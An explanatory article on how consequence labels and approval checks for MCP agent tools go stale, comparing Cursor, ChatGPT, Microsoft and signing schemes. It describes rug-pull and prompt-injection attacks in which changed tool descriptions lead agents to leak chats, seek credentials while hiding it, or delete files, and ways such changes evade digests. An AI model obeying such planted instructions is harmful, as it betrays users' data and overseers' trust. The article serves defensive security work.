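# Keeping consequence labels for AI agent tools accurate as the tools change

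## What a consequence label asserts and how it goes out of date

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay a bill. A wrong call to a search tool wastes a second, but one to a payment tool loses money. The model may make such a call because it misread the task or because an attacker planted an instruction in something it read. Some agent applications therefore pause for a person's approval before certain calls.

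An application can use a *consequence label* for each tool to decide which calls to stop. The label states what a call may do, such as read, change or delete data, spend money, or publish. The application uses the label to assign an *approval tier*, which determines whether it runs the call automatically, asks a person, or refuses. The label describes the tool as it was when the label was written, so a later change to the tool can make the label wrong, which is called *label drift*.

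### From the model's reply to the code that runs

Most of the evidence on label drift for agents concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common protocol through which AI applications discover and call tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalog of threats to the protocol, describes three roles. The *host* is the application the person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A *server* is a process that offers tools. The *client* is the part of the host that holds the connection to one server. A server may run on the user's own machine or at a web address that someone else operates, and the host can inspect much less when someone else operates it.

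A tool call takes four steps. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* page (2026) defines the messages and leaves the decision in step 3 largely to the host.

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server answers with a *tool definition* for each tool: a name, a description in plain language, an input schema (a formal account of the arguments the tool accepts), and optional extras such as a display title.
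2. The host shows these definitions to the model. The model picks a tool and returns its name with a set of arguments.
3. The host decides whether to forward the call. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, call the host the "policy enforcement point" because it can intercept a request and ask the user first.
4. The client sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, and some piece of code runs.

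Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that an ordinary call doesn't identify the definition the model read or the code that will handle the request. The host selects the binary, the configuration and the replica (one of several running copies) separately. A wait for approval, a dropped connection or a software rollout can occur after the model reads the definition and before the call runs, so the code that handles the call may differ from the code that was behind the definition when the model read it.

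An MCP server can notify clients that its list of tools has changed, though the specification recommends this rather than requiring it. Until a notice arrives, a client may reuse its stored copy of the list for a set time, which is five minutes in the example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) caching rules. But if a developer rewrites a tool's code without changing its definition, the list stays the same, so even a server that follows the recommendation would not send a notice.

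### The server's own hints

In MCP, a server may label a tool definition with four yes-or-no hints, called annotations. The meanings and defaults below come from Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the official C# software development kit, and the uses come from a post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default if absent | What a client might do when it is true |
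|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool creates, updates and deletes no data in any system | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, where "false" means they only add | true | Warn before running |
| `idempotentHint` | A repeat of the same call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

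The defaults are worst-case assumptions. A tool with no annotations counts as one that changes things, possibly destructively, that shouldn't be casually repeated, and that reaches outside its own domain.

The server supplies the hints, and it can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. This undermines the most useful hint, `readOnlyHint`. As the Model Context Protocol blog explains, that hint informs one decision, whether to skip a confirmation, and skipping it only makes sense for someone who already believes the hint. A host can act on a hint that a tool needs more caution, whoever sent it, because following a false one only adds an unnecessary prompt. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works roughly this way. A destructive annotation always triggers a request for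 approval, even if the same tool also has a read-only hint.

Even a hint from a trusted server can be inaccurate, because it records what an honest developer believed when writing it and can go out of date like any other label.

Many tools have no hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry, the public catalog of servers and their published versions. About a quarter of the tools had no annotations, but 45% of the tools came from a single publisher that fills in every field. Among the rest, 47.2% had no annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools from randomly drawn servers had none. On each of those servers, either all of the tools were annotated or none were.

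### Labels that somebody infers

To get labels for the remaining tools, or labels that don't depend on trusting the server, a host has to infer them from code, a specification or documentation.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which uses a rulebook to search Python source code and tool metadata for signs of high-risk capabilities, with an optional test run in a sandbox. Inferring labels from a specification can be almost mechanical. In StackOne's *mcp tool annotations*, a vendor's guide to its own connectors, each action lists its effects, and fixed rules turn those effects into hints. A tool is read-only if every effect is "read" or "search", and destructive if any effect is "delete".

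Documentation is the easiest source to use and the least reliable. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tool descriptions fail to match the code. Their program starts at the function that handles a tool call, follows calls into the project's other functions up to three levels deep, and records sensitive operations such as network requests. It then prompts a language model with two opposed questions, whether the description fits this code and whether it conflicts with it, and uses a further query to settle any disagreement. Of 19,200 tools, 1,907 had descriptions that did not fit. For about a quarter of these, some 470 tools, the main problem was side effects missing from the description. Anyone who labeled those tools from their descriptions could have missed an effect from the first day. Shi and colleagues list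 stale documentation and feature drift among the innocent causes, so some of the mismatches they counted may have arisen as the tools changed.

Reading code is better, but the program in the same study follows calls only within the project. A label based on such an analysis therefore relies on unchecked assumptions about how outside libraries behave.

A simple rule can turn a label into a tier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* treats any tool without `readOnlyHint` as a write action, and write actions need confirmation by default. Few hosts do even this much. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the default path of a tool call through the source code of 41 open-source hosts and agent software kits. Thirty-two had no approval step, seven prompted before ordinary calls, one (the command-line version of Codex) decided from annotations, and one left the decision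 to a language model. Label drift has no effect in a host that ignores labels.

### Five things that can change underneath a label

An inferred label is a claim about one combination of five things:

- the tool definition, which determines what calls the model can form;
- the implementation, meaning here the server's own code;
- the dependencies, meaning the outside libraries which that code uses;
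- the configuration, such as settings, flags and credentials;
- the remote service, if the tool passes its work on to a system that someone else runs.

Kim and Kang reason in the opposite direction but reach nearly the same list. In their design, the artifact, configuration, flags and dependencies together identify what interprets a call.

A hypothetical tool, `archive_invoice`, runs on a small accounting server and takes one argument, an invoice number. Its code uses a storage library to copy the invoice into an archive folder at a cloud storage provider, then marks the original as archived. An analyst reads all of this and labels the tool "changes data; deletes nothing; publishes nothing". The host automatically runs calls with this label. The cases that follow each change one part of this setup.

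| What changes | The change | What a call may now lead to | What the client could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The schema used to reject every extra field. It now lists `purge`, an option the code has always obeyed | Deletion of the original, if the model sets `purge` | The new field, in `tools/list` |
| Implementation | A new release deletes the original once the copy succeeds | Deletion on every call | Nothing in `tools/list`; a new package version, if the host installs the server itself |
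| Dependencies | A new release of the storage library overwrites archived files of the same name instead of keeping both | Loss of an older invoice | Nothing in `tools/list`; a changed library, if the host can inspect the installed packages |
| Configuration | The operator points the archive at a folder open to anyone with the link | Publication | Nothing, unless the host holds the server's settings |
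| Remote service | The storage provider starts emptying archive folders after 90 days | Deletion three months later | Nothing |

All five changes make the label wrong, and MCP itself reveals only one of them. The last four are *behavioral changes*, meaning that the same call now does something else. They can also be *silent changes*, which leave the tool's name or version unchanged and give the user no notice. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) tested the hardest case, a server that changes its behavior but keeps its schema. The server got past every client-side rule the paper compared, including one that requires asking the user again after any schema change.

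A change that the client can detect may also be harmless. If the developer corrects a spelling mistake in the description of `archive_invoice`, the client can detect the edit, but the label is still correct. A client that reacts to every change it can detect will prompt the user about spelling corrections and still miss the open folder.

### Harmless change, accident and rug pull

Most edits to software don't change its consequences. Ameur and colleagues offer a workable test for new arguments. An argument carries authority if its value can redirect the action to another target, send data somewhere, switch the account the action runs under or change how it executes. For example, a web address to notify carries authority, while a page number for search results does not. An update is harmless if it adds only arguments without authority and leaves the effects of existing calls unchanged.

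Accidental drift comes from people who mean well. In the example, neither the library's maintainers nor the storage provider had heard of the label. The maintainers thought duplicate files were a bug, and the provider wanted to save space.

A *rug pull* is a deliberate attack in which a server behaves well until users have approved it, then becomes malicious. Shen and colleagues define it as a change in behavior after the initial audit, and attribute it to MCP's lack of a required cryptographic check on a server's identity or content. Gaire and colleagues add a supply-chain variant, in which a rogue update changes a tool's functions or metadata without notice.

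The altered code can look identical in the accidental and deliberate cases, so a host that only wants correct labels doesn't need to determine motive. Motive does affect which signals the host can rely on. A careless developer will often raise the version number or rewrite the description as part of a normal release, while an attacker has a strong incentive to leave both unchanged. Quiet changes are not rare among servers in general. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 40.6% of registry servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise while keeping the same identifiers.

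### Which direction the label drifts

If $E$ is the set of effects a call may have and $L$ is the set the label lists, the label is safe to rely on as long as $E \subseteq L$. Shi and colleagues apply the same condition to descriptions when they count undeclared side effects.

If a change adds an effect to $E$ that is not in $L$, the drift is towards greater consequences, and the host may automatically run a call it should have asked about. This happens only if the missing effect would have moved the tool into a stricter tier. A tool that already prompts will still prompt, but the person will be approving calls based on a wrong description of what will happen.

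An experiment by Yao and colleagues gives some idea of the harm an attacker can do when an approval step is missing. They asked agents to list some notes and delete one, and hid in the list an instruction to delete a second note, "tax records 2025". Four of the five low-cost models they tested deleted it in 479 of 960 runs. When the server's only protection was a destructive annotation, all 180 attempts succeeded, because the agent software had no approval step that would use the annotation.

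If instead $E$ shrinks, for example because the storage provider adds a recycle bin, the label overstates the danger and the user answers a few unnecessary prompts. This mistake does less harm, which is why an unknown tool should start in a strict tier, but strictness can add many prompts. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host prompted for every tool except those annotated read-only or non-destructive. They paired tools with 25 applications. The share of pairings in which a destructive tool runs unapproved would drop from 60.7% to 5.4%, but the share that prompt for tools that turned out not to be destructive would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who see that many prompts may stop reading them, and Shen and colleagues list this consent fatigue as a threat.

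The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labeled safe in their annotations. Those annotations may have been wrong from the start, but the effect is the same as drift because a host that relies on labels will treat the tools as safe.

### Pins, version numbers and digests

Software developers have standard ways to prevent a component from changing or to detect when it has changed. A *version pin* is a rule that a tool or dependency must stay at one named release. A host that pins the invoice server to release 1.4.2 will not switch to 1.5.0 when it is released.

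*Semantic versioning* is a common convention for version numbers. Developers raise the first number for a change that breaks existing callers, the second for a compatible addition and the third for a fix. The numbers describe compatibility, which Ameur and colleagues distinguish sharply from authority. Adding the optional `purge` field breaks no existing call, so it would count as a compatible addition.

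A *digest*, or hash, is a short fingerprint computed from exact bytes, and in practice it changes if any byte changes. A host can store a digest next to the label and treat the label as stale when the digest changes, but it must decide what the digest should cover. A server may send the same definition with its fields in a different order, so before computing the digest the host needs *canonicalization*, which puts the data into one standard form with fixed order and spacing so that differences in layout don't change the digest.

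## Cursor and ChatGPT: what an approval is tied to

A host can tie a user's stored approval to a tool's name, the text of its definition, the command that starts the server, or the server's code. Anything the approval isn't tied to can change later without a new prompt. Cursor and ChatGPT tied approvals to different things, so they differ in which changes trigger a new prompt.

### Cursor: approval by name

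A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the user's machine, and optional arguments for that command. Programmers on the same project usually share this file through a repository. Cursor prompted the user for approval the first time it read an entry.

Up to version 1.2.4, Cursor tied that approval to the entry's name alone. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report from the security company Check Point, found that anyone able to edit the file could put a different command under an approved name. Cursor then ran the new command without asking, and again each time the user opened the project. In a test, the researchers got a harmless command approved, then replaced it with one that gave them remote access to the machine.

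The edit to the configuration also changed the implementation, because the command determines which program acts as the server. A label inferred from the original program would describe a program that no longer ran, even though the tool definitions could have stayed the same word for word.

Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor's developers on July 16, 2025, and they released version 1.3 on July 29. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), followed on August 1, and Check Point's report on August 5. The record rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10 (high). After the first approval, the attack needs no further action from the victim, but the attacker must have write access to the shared repository or the victim's own files, which keeps the score from being higher. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added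 an assessment on August 4 that listed no exploitation, but this was before Check Point published the details, so it doesn't show whether attackers used the flaw afterwards.

Since version 1.3, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggers a new prompt, and the user has to approve or reject the change before it takes effect. The release notes didn't mention the vulnerability, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version to confirm the fix.

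The new rule covers the text of the entry but not the program it starts. If the command runs a script stored in another file, someone can change the script without changing the entry. A command that downloads the latest release of a package has the same gap, because the package can change while the entry stays the same.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Three months before Check Point's report to Cursor, *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, warned of a similar weakness called a rug pull, in which a tool's description changes after the user has approved the tool. It recommended that clients pin tools and check each description against a stored hash. A week later, Invariant Labs built a rug pull attack.

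*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to two servers. One was a genuine server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and the other was the researchers' own, which offered a random fact of the day. The first time the researchers' server launched, it sent a harmless description of the fact tool. The second time, it sent a description that instructed the model to use a different phone number whenever it sent a WhatsApp message and to include the user's earlier chats. The agent complied and leaked the chat history. The host never told the user that the description had changed.

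The agent didn't need to call the fact tool. A label such as "reads data; changes nothing" could have stayed true of that tool's code, while the harm came through the WhatsApp server's send function, whose definition and code had not changed. A host that re-checks a changed definition therefore has to consider both whether the tool's own label still fits and what the new text may lead the model to do with *other* tools.

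Cursor also asked for approval before sending the message, as it should have. But the dialog showed a raw phone number, which few people would recognize as wrong, and a message that appeared to be just "Hi". The stolen chats were further to the right, out of view, and the dialog had no visible scrollbar. The user therefore had little chance of noticing the theft, even though the send function was in the right tier.

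Invariant Labs ran this test on its own setup, with no real victims, and showed that the attack was possible with the hosts of the time. It did not report a success rate over repeated runs or estimate how often servers do this. Comparing definitions would have exposed this attack, but it would have missed the one in a second experiment from the same post. There, the researchers put similar instructions into an ordinary incoming WhatsApp message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts without any malicious server.

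By August 2026, someone was trying this method in public. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report from Pillar Security, describes a server with two tools, one to format text and one to summarize it. The server sent ordinary definitions until a client had made three tool calls. It then sent definitions containing instructions for the agent to look for login keys and other credentials and hide this from the user. Within 74 minutes, one GitHub account submitted 23 proposals to unrelated software projects, most of which would have added the server to a project's configuration. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were open, and GitHub showed none as merged. This is good evidence that someone attempted the attack, but not that any credentials were stolen.

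Because of the three-call delay, a host has to compare definitions every time the server sends them. A host that checks only at installation or startup would store the harmless version and miss the switch, which comes mid-session.

### ChatGPT workspaces: an administrator refreshes the copy

ChatGPT connects to remote servers, so it has no local command or program file to compare. It stores a copy of the tool definitions instead. The rules for that copy depend on whether a company added the server to its own workspace or a developer published it for everyone.

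OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* sets out the workspace rules, which still applied in November 2026:

1. An administrator, or a member with permission, enters the server's address. ChatGPT scans the server and lists its tools.
2. An administrator publishes the connection to the workspace. ChatGPT keeps what OpenAI calls a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs.
3. The server's developer later adds a tool or edits a definition. ChatGPT goes on using the snapshot.
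4. An administrator selects Refresh to fetch the current definitions. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, ChatGPT displays changes to existing tools as a diff, which sets the old and new versions against each other, and leaves new tools switched off.
5. The administrator reviews the update and publishes it.

Nothing prompts the administrator to begin step 4. OpenAI states that it does not proactively notify administrators when an app needs review, and that users whose calls fail get no prompt to update. An administrator may first hear of a change from a colleague whose request has failed.

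If the developer adds an optional parameter, such as `purge` in the invoice example, the tool may keep working as before. The snapshot protects the user in this case, because the model still reads the old schema and nothing in it prompts the model to set `purge`. But renaming a required parameter can cause calls in the old form to return errors until an administrator refreshes the tools.

For apps that support it, administrators can also choose in advance whether to enable all new actions, only new read actions, or none, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. The read-only option uses a simple consequence label to determine which new tools a person reviews. This is convenient, but a tool wrongly labeled as a read is enabled without review.

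### Public plugins: from resubmission to daily scans

OpenAI distributes public MCP servers as *plugins*, packages that can contain a server, written instructions called skills, or both. For most of 2026, plugin developers had to submit every change to a tool definition for review. A user in the forum thread *Versioning for ChatGPT Apps* quoted OpenAI's documentation as describing tool names, signatures and descriptions as "locked for safety" after publication. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Submit plugins* still required the developer to scan the server again, submit a new version, wait for approval and then publish it.

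The rule applied even to very small edits. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer posting as jbrodriguez had changed one tool description, but reinstalling the plugin didn't bring up the new text. The reply was that this was expected and that the change needed a new reviewed version.

By November OpenAI had replaced resubmission with "continuous review" for tool definitions. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a daily scan of each published server, and developers can request another scan right after a release. *Remote MCP server review requirements* explains how OpenAI handles each kind of change. The table compares these rules with those for a company's own workspace.

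| Change on the server | Custom server in a workspace | Public plugin |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Unavailable until an administrator refreshes the list and enables it | Available once it passes automated checks |
| Edited description or schema | Old copy stays until an administrator publishes the update | Old copy stays until the new one passes automated checks |
| Deleted tool | Calls can fail until an administrator refreshes the list | Disappears as soon as a scan detects the deletion |
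| New code behind the same definition | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |

The scan treats each tool separately. In OpenAI's example, a developer adds `create_note`, gives `search` a new folder parameter and deletes `archive_note`. If the new tool passes the checks but the change to `search` is held, users get `create_note`, lose `archive_note` and keep the old version of `search`. The developer can see the held definition next to the live one in OpenAI's submission portal, then either fix the problem and rescan or appeal to the review team. Automatic updates pause during an appeal.

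Developers still have to submit a new version when they change the plugin's listing or its skills. If they move the server to a different host name, they have to submit a new plugin.

This substantially changes what an approval means. Under the old rule, ChatGPT used definitions that had been reviewed as part of a particular version. Now a definition that passes automated checks replaces the previous one without a new version. OpenAI lists hints that don't match a tool's behavior among its common reasons for rejecting plugins. But if a developer adds a delete option to a tool and describes it accurately, OpenAI may have no reason to reject the update, even though it makes a company's "deletes nothing" label wrong. A host that keeps its own labels would need to re-analyze a tool after each accepted update.

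OpenAI also defines the hints differently in the two guides. In August, it told developers in *Submit plugins* to set `openWorldHint` to true for write tools that can change publicly visible material on the internet. In the November review requirements, it extended this to any tool that accesses the public internet, and gave read-only web search as an example. A developer who followed the August wording for a search tool might have to change the hint even though the tool hasn't changed. A stored label therefore needs a note of which definitions it was written under.

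### What a frozen definition leaves free

OpenAI states the limit of its method: it "retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation." Every call goes to the live server. Developers can deploy a server-only fix without a scan or a new version, as long as the fix preserves the published contract, meaning the definitions ChatGPT already holds.

The snapshot stops only one of the five changes to `archive_invoice` described earlier, the new `purge` field. The other four leave the definition unchanged, and ChatGPT can't inspect them. A later section covers real cases of code that changed while the definition stayed the same.

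Freezing can delay a warning even when the developer is honest about a change. Suppose the developer of `archive_invoice` releases code that deletes originals and, on the same day, rewrites the description and sets `destructiveHint` to true. In a public plugin, the new code runs as soon as it is deployed, but the old description and hint stay in use until a scan picks up the new ones and they pass the checks. That could take a day, or longer if OpenAI holds the update. In a workspace, the old description stays until an administrator refreshes it. Until then, the tool deletes files under a definition that doesn't mention deletion.

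A developer can avoid this by putting the new behavior in a new tool with its own name, because ChatGPT doesn't offer a new tool until its definition has passed the checks. A host could also shorten the gap by applying stricter hints immediately and holding only the looser ones. OpenAI already handles deletions similarly, removing a tool from the list without waiting for the checks.

### Microsoft: fixed on Windows, fetched live in Copilot

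Microsoft started from a stricter rule. In May, its *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) listed the requirements for a server to appear in the Windows registry of MCP servers. The server's tool definitions could not change at runtime, its developer had to sign the code, and it had to declare the privileges it needed. Microsoft added that these requirements might change. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced the feature's public preview that November.

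The rule on definitions has survived in a more specific form. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* requires a developer to list the server's tools in a manifest, a file that comes with the server. What the server sends at runtime, including its name and version, must match the manifest exactly, and the server must not change its tools, descriptions or schemas while running. A server that breaks the rule can't run in the default mode. Microsoft also requires servers that run in Windows' isolated agent session to carry a fixed tool list. Its documentation still described the feature as a preview in mid-2026, and users can turn on a setting that lets some servers run with fewer protections.

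The WhatsApp demonstration and the Deadbugz server both depended on a definition that changed after it was first seen, so both would fail a comparison with a fixed manifest. Windows also has an advantage over ChatGPT because a local server's code arrives in the same package as its definitions. A developer must ship an update to change either one, and a host could re-analyze the server when that update arrives.

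The package still doesn't determine what a call will do. A signature identifies the publisher and lets Microsoft revoke the server, but the same publisher can sign a new release that behaves differently. Servers in the isolated session can also reach the internet, so they may depend on remote services that change without an update to the package.

Microsoft is moving in the opposite direction with Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Copilot agents have so far used a tool list that the developer fixed at publication. Under "dynamic tool discovery", which is rolling out first to Microsoft's own agents, the platform fetches the tool definitions from the server in each session and compares them with the last known set. It then screens every new or modified tool with automated classifiers, including one for hidden instructions to the model, and blocks any that fail. Administrators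 can see on an agent's details page that its tools may change, but they can't turn off dynamic discovery alone. If they object to it, they have to block the agent.

The difference between the two products makes some sense. On Windows, a frozen definition comes with the code it describes. Copilot's agents use servers that can change at any time, so a frozen definition may fall behind the code. Fetching a fresh definition keeps the description closer to what the developer currently believes the tool does. But it also gives a malicious server more chances to send new instructions, and Copilot then depends on the classifiers to recognize them.

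### The cost of asking again

Microsoft made the change partly because of delays. It puts the time to release a new tool or retire an old one under the fixed list at "days to weeks". Developers on OpenAI's forum described similar waits under the earlier rule. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, one developer reported that a review took about two weeks, and another contributor advised keeping old tools running for two or three further versions so the published definitions would still work. These waits held up changes to what the model reads, but not security fixes to a server's code, because OpenAI never froze the code.

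Broken apps were the more visible problem. In *MCP App updates / notification*, Shay-NoodleSeed complained that existing users had to reconnect an app after each new version but weren't notified. For users, the app "simply stops working", and the developer gets the support requests. Someone replied that this was a known limitation. In *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission*, a team wanted to change how its server communicated with ChatGPT but feared that deploying the change would break the published app. The team considered running a second copy of the server just for the review, which it called extremely wasteful.

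These complaints come from a handful of developers and don't show how many apps broke or for how long. But if every edit to a description means a two-week review and perhaps a broken app, developers have an incentive to leave the description alone and change only the code. That is the worst outcome for anyone who infers labels from descriptions. Continuous review should weaken this incentive because most edits no longer need a submission, though OpenAI has given no figures on how long updates now take.

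There is less evidence about how users respond to prompts. Cursor's rule since version 1.3 is easy to understand and hard to evade, but it triggers the same prompt for an added space as for a new command. A programmer who has approved a dozen spacing changes may well approve the next change without reading it, though neither Check Point nor OpenAI has reported how often users read these prompts. Yao and colleagues calculated unnecessary prompts for tool calls and did not measure what people do when a tool changes. The WhatsApp dialog doesn't show whether users read prompts either, because it hid the stolen text even from attentive users.

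OpenAI lets people reduce the number of approval prompts. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask every time, before making changes, or only before important changes. With the last setting, the label's accuracy matters more, because a call that ChatGPT wrongly classifies as unimportant runs without a prompt.

Commentators disagree somewhat about how much change should trigger a new approval request. After the WhatsApp demonstration, the programmer Simon Willison argued that clients should alert users whenever a description changes. Fogel also wants changes to be visible, but asks for renewed approval only before the changed tool can influence sensitive actions, such as reading credentials or sending email. Fogel's version seems better suited to frequent updates. A host could log a spelling correction without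 interrupting the user, and ask again only when a change might affect a payment or a deletion. The host would have to analyze each change before deciding whether to ask, because a label written for the old definition can't show which kind of change was made.

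## Hashing tool definitions: what a digest covers and what it misses

A host can detect a rewritten definition, such as the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, by comparing digests. The changes it detects depend on which parts of the definition it hashes, which server it records the digest under, and how often it fetches the definition again.

### ETDI: signed definitions with version numbers

In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) proposed an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. Under ETDI, a definition includes a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, as well as the usual name, description and schemas. The tool's provider signs all of this with a private key. A client with the matching public key can check that the provider signed the definition and that nobody has altered it since. Any change to the definition requires a new version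 and a new signature.

The permissions are often OAuth scopes. OAuth is a standard way to give a program limited access to an account, and a scope defines part of that access, such as permission to read a calendar but not edit it. A list of scopes resembles a consequence label, except that the provider writes it.

When a definition arrives, the client runs this check:

1. Verify the signature. If it is invalid, reject the tool.
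2. Look up the definition the user last approved under this tool's ID. If there is none, ask the user to approve the tool.
3. If there is one, compare the versions and, where they match, the digests, as in the table below.
4. If the tool passes, store its ID, version, digest and permissions as the new approval.

| Version received | Digest | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Same as approved | Same | Accepts the tool without a prompt |
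| Same as approved | Different | Logs possible tampering and asks the user to approve again |
| Newer | Not compared | Asks the user to approve the new version |
| Older | Not compared | Logs a warning, then allows, warns or blocks, depending on the host's policy |

The second row covers a definition that changed while its version number stayed the same. The signature check in step 1 has already passed, so the provider or someone with the provider's key must have signed the changed text. If an outsider had altered the definition in transit, that check would have failed.

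An older version may contain a flaw that the provider has since fixed. Bhatt and colleagues mention the policy for this case only in a comment in their pseudocode, which then continues to step 4. Code copied literally from it would replace the newer approval with the older one without prompting anyone.

A host could store its own consequence label with the digest in one record, an arrangement called *content binding*. In the `archive_invoice` example, the new `purge` field would change the digest and make the label stale even if the developer didn't raise the version number.

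ETDI can miss a change made only to a tool's code. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate a rug pull with a "Daily Wallpaper" tool whose provider later adds code that searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The tool is still labeled version 1.0. ETDI requires a new version for any change in functionality, but the client can check only the definition it receives. If the provider ignores the rule, the old signature and digest still match.

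The paper gives two partial answers. First, a provider can include in the tool's definition a hash of its API contract, a formal description of the requests the tool accepts and the responses it returns, so that a change to the contract also changes the definition. But the wallpaper tool could start uploading files without changing its contract. Second, a policy engine can allow or refuse each call according to the tool, action, resource and circumstances. This can limit what the tool reaches through services that enforce the policy, but it does much less against a program on the user's own machine that can already open the user's files.

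Bhatt and colleagues link to a prototype and argue from the design that ETDI defeats both rug pulls and impersonation. They report no measurements of attacks caught, time added to each call or how users respond to prompts. They acknowledge that the checks add delay and that hosts would have to design the approval prompts carefully. Adoption is also a problem, because a client can verify a signature only if the provider has signed the definition. A host can compute and compare digests without the provider's help, so the digest is the easier part of ETDI to adopt.

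### Which fields to hash

An approval dialog typically shows a tool's name and description, but a digest of only those two fields doesn't cover the rest of the definition. A definition can also contain a display title, icons, input and output schemas, and the hints described earlier. A server can also add fields that the protocol doesn't define.

The most detailed comparison of these choices comes from *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project in which jkelly-dev1 tested 20 ways to compute a digest, combining four sets of fields with five ways to standardize them. The test used eight harmful changes that a digest should catch and three harmless ones it should ignore. The harmless changes reordered the fields, rewrote a schema in an equivalent form, and altered the spacing of a description.

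Each cell below gives the number of harmful changes caught, out of eight, followed by the number of false alarms, out of three.

| Fields hashed | As received | Keys sorted | Keys sorted, text folded | Keys sorted, references resolved | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Name and description | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| All declared fields | 6 / 3 | 6 / 2 | 5 / 1 | 6 / 1 | 5 / 0 |
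| Whole object as received | 7 / 3 | 7 / 2 | 6 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |

The folded digest of the name and description caught one in eight harmful changes and never raised a false alarm. jkelly-dev1 considers this the worst option to deploy because the operator would see few alerts and assume that the tools weren't changing, with nothing to suggest that the check was failing.

Five of the missed changes were in fields outside the name and description:

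- a hint that now marked a destructive tool as read-only
- a schema that accepted more arguments than before
- a display title that imitated another tool's
- an instruction in a field that MCP doesn't define
- a mark in the schema that tells the client to copy an argument into an HTTP header, where intermediaries on the network can read it

The changed hint matters most to a host that uses hints to choose approval tiers, because the host would stop requesting approval before a destructive call. The header mark can also make a label wrong. If the marked argument is an access token, the call now exposes a credential to every proxy on its route, even though the tool's name, description and code haven't changed. The Model Context Protocol specification advises developers not to mark passwords, keys or personal data this way, but leaves the choice to them.

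"All declared fields" means every field the protocol defines for a tool, which excludes the planted field. A host can catch it only by hashing the object exactly as it arrived. The official Python SDK drops unknown top-level fields when it reads a definition, so a client that hashes the SDK's version of the object would get a matching digest despite the planted field. jkelly-dev1's client avoids this by reading the server's message before the SDK discards anything.

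*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for signing MCP messages and tools, uses a digest that covers a narrower set of fields: the name, the description, the input schema and the web origin of the tool's author. It rightly includes the description, because attackers often hide instructions there, but it leaves out the title, the output schema and the hints. This digest should catch four of jkelly-dev1's eight harmful changes. It would miss the switch to read-only, so it's a poor fit for a host that bases its labels on hints.

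jkelly-dev1's test has clear limits. It covers eleven changes to five tools, all chosen by one developer. The scores apply to that collection and don't estimate how often real servers make such changes. Three harmless changes are also too few to predict how many unnecessary prompts a user would see. jkelly-dev1 didn't count a new version number inside a description as harmless, for instance, because it alters text that the model reads. Many users would probably disagree.

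### Sorting keys, resolving references and folding text

Canonicalization can involve several operations, and they don't all have the same cost.

Sorting keys produces the fixed order and spacing described earlier, but programs can still write the same number differently. For example, given 1.0, JavaScript writes `1` and Python writes `1.0`. Sharif's draft therefore uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that also fixes the format of numbers. Two clients that follow it should get the same bytes from the same definition.

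*Resolving references* means replacing each `$ref` in a schema with the definition it points to. A developer can move part of a schema into a shared definition without changing what the tool accepts. If the client resolves references before computing the digest, the digest then stays the same.

In jkelly-dev1's test, neither operation caused a digest to miss a harmful change. With both applied to the whole object, the digest still caught seven changes, and false alarms fell from three to one. A client that resolves references has to limit how deeply it follows them, but it must still include whatever lies beyond the limit in the digest. Otherwise, two schemas that differ only beyond the limit would have the same digest.

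*Folding text* removes invisible characters, collapses runs of spaces and converts some variant characters to a standard form. This eliminated the last false alarm, the change in spacing, but it also hid a harmful change, which used formatting characters to make the description look different on screen from the text the model reads. Folding deletes these characters before the digest is computed, so the digest stays the same even though the approval dialog misleads the reader.

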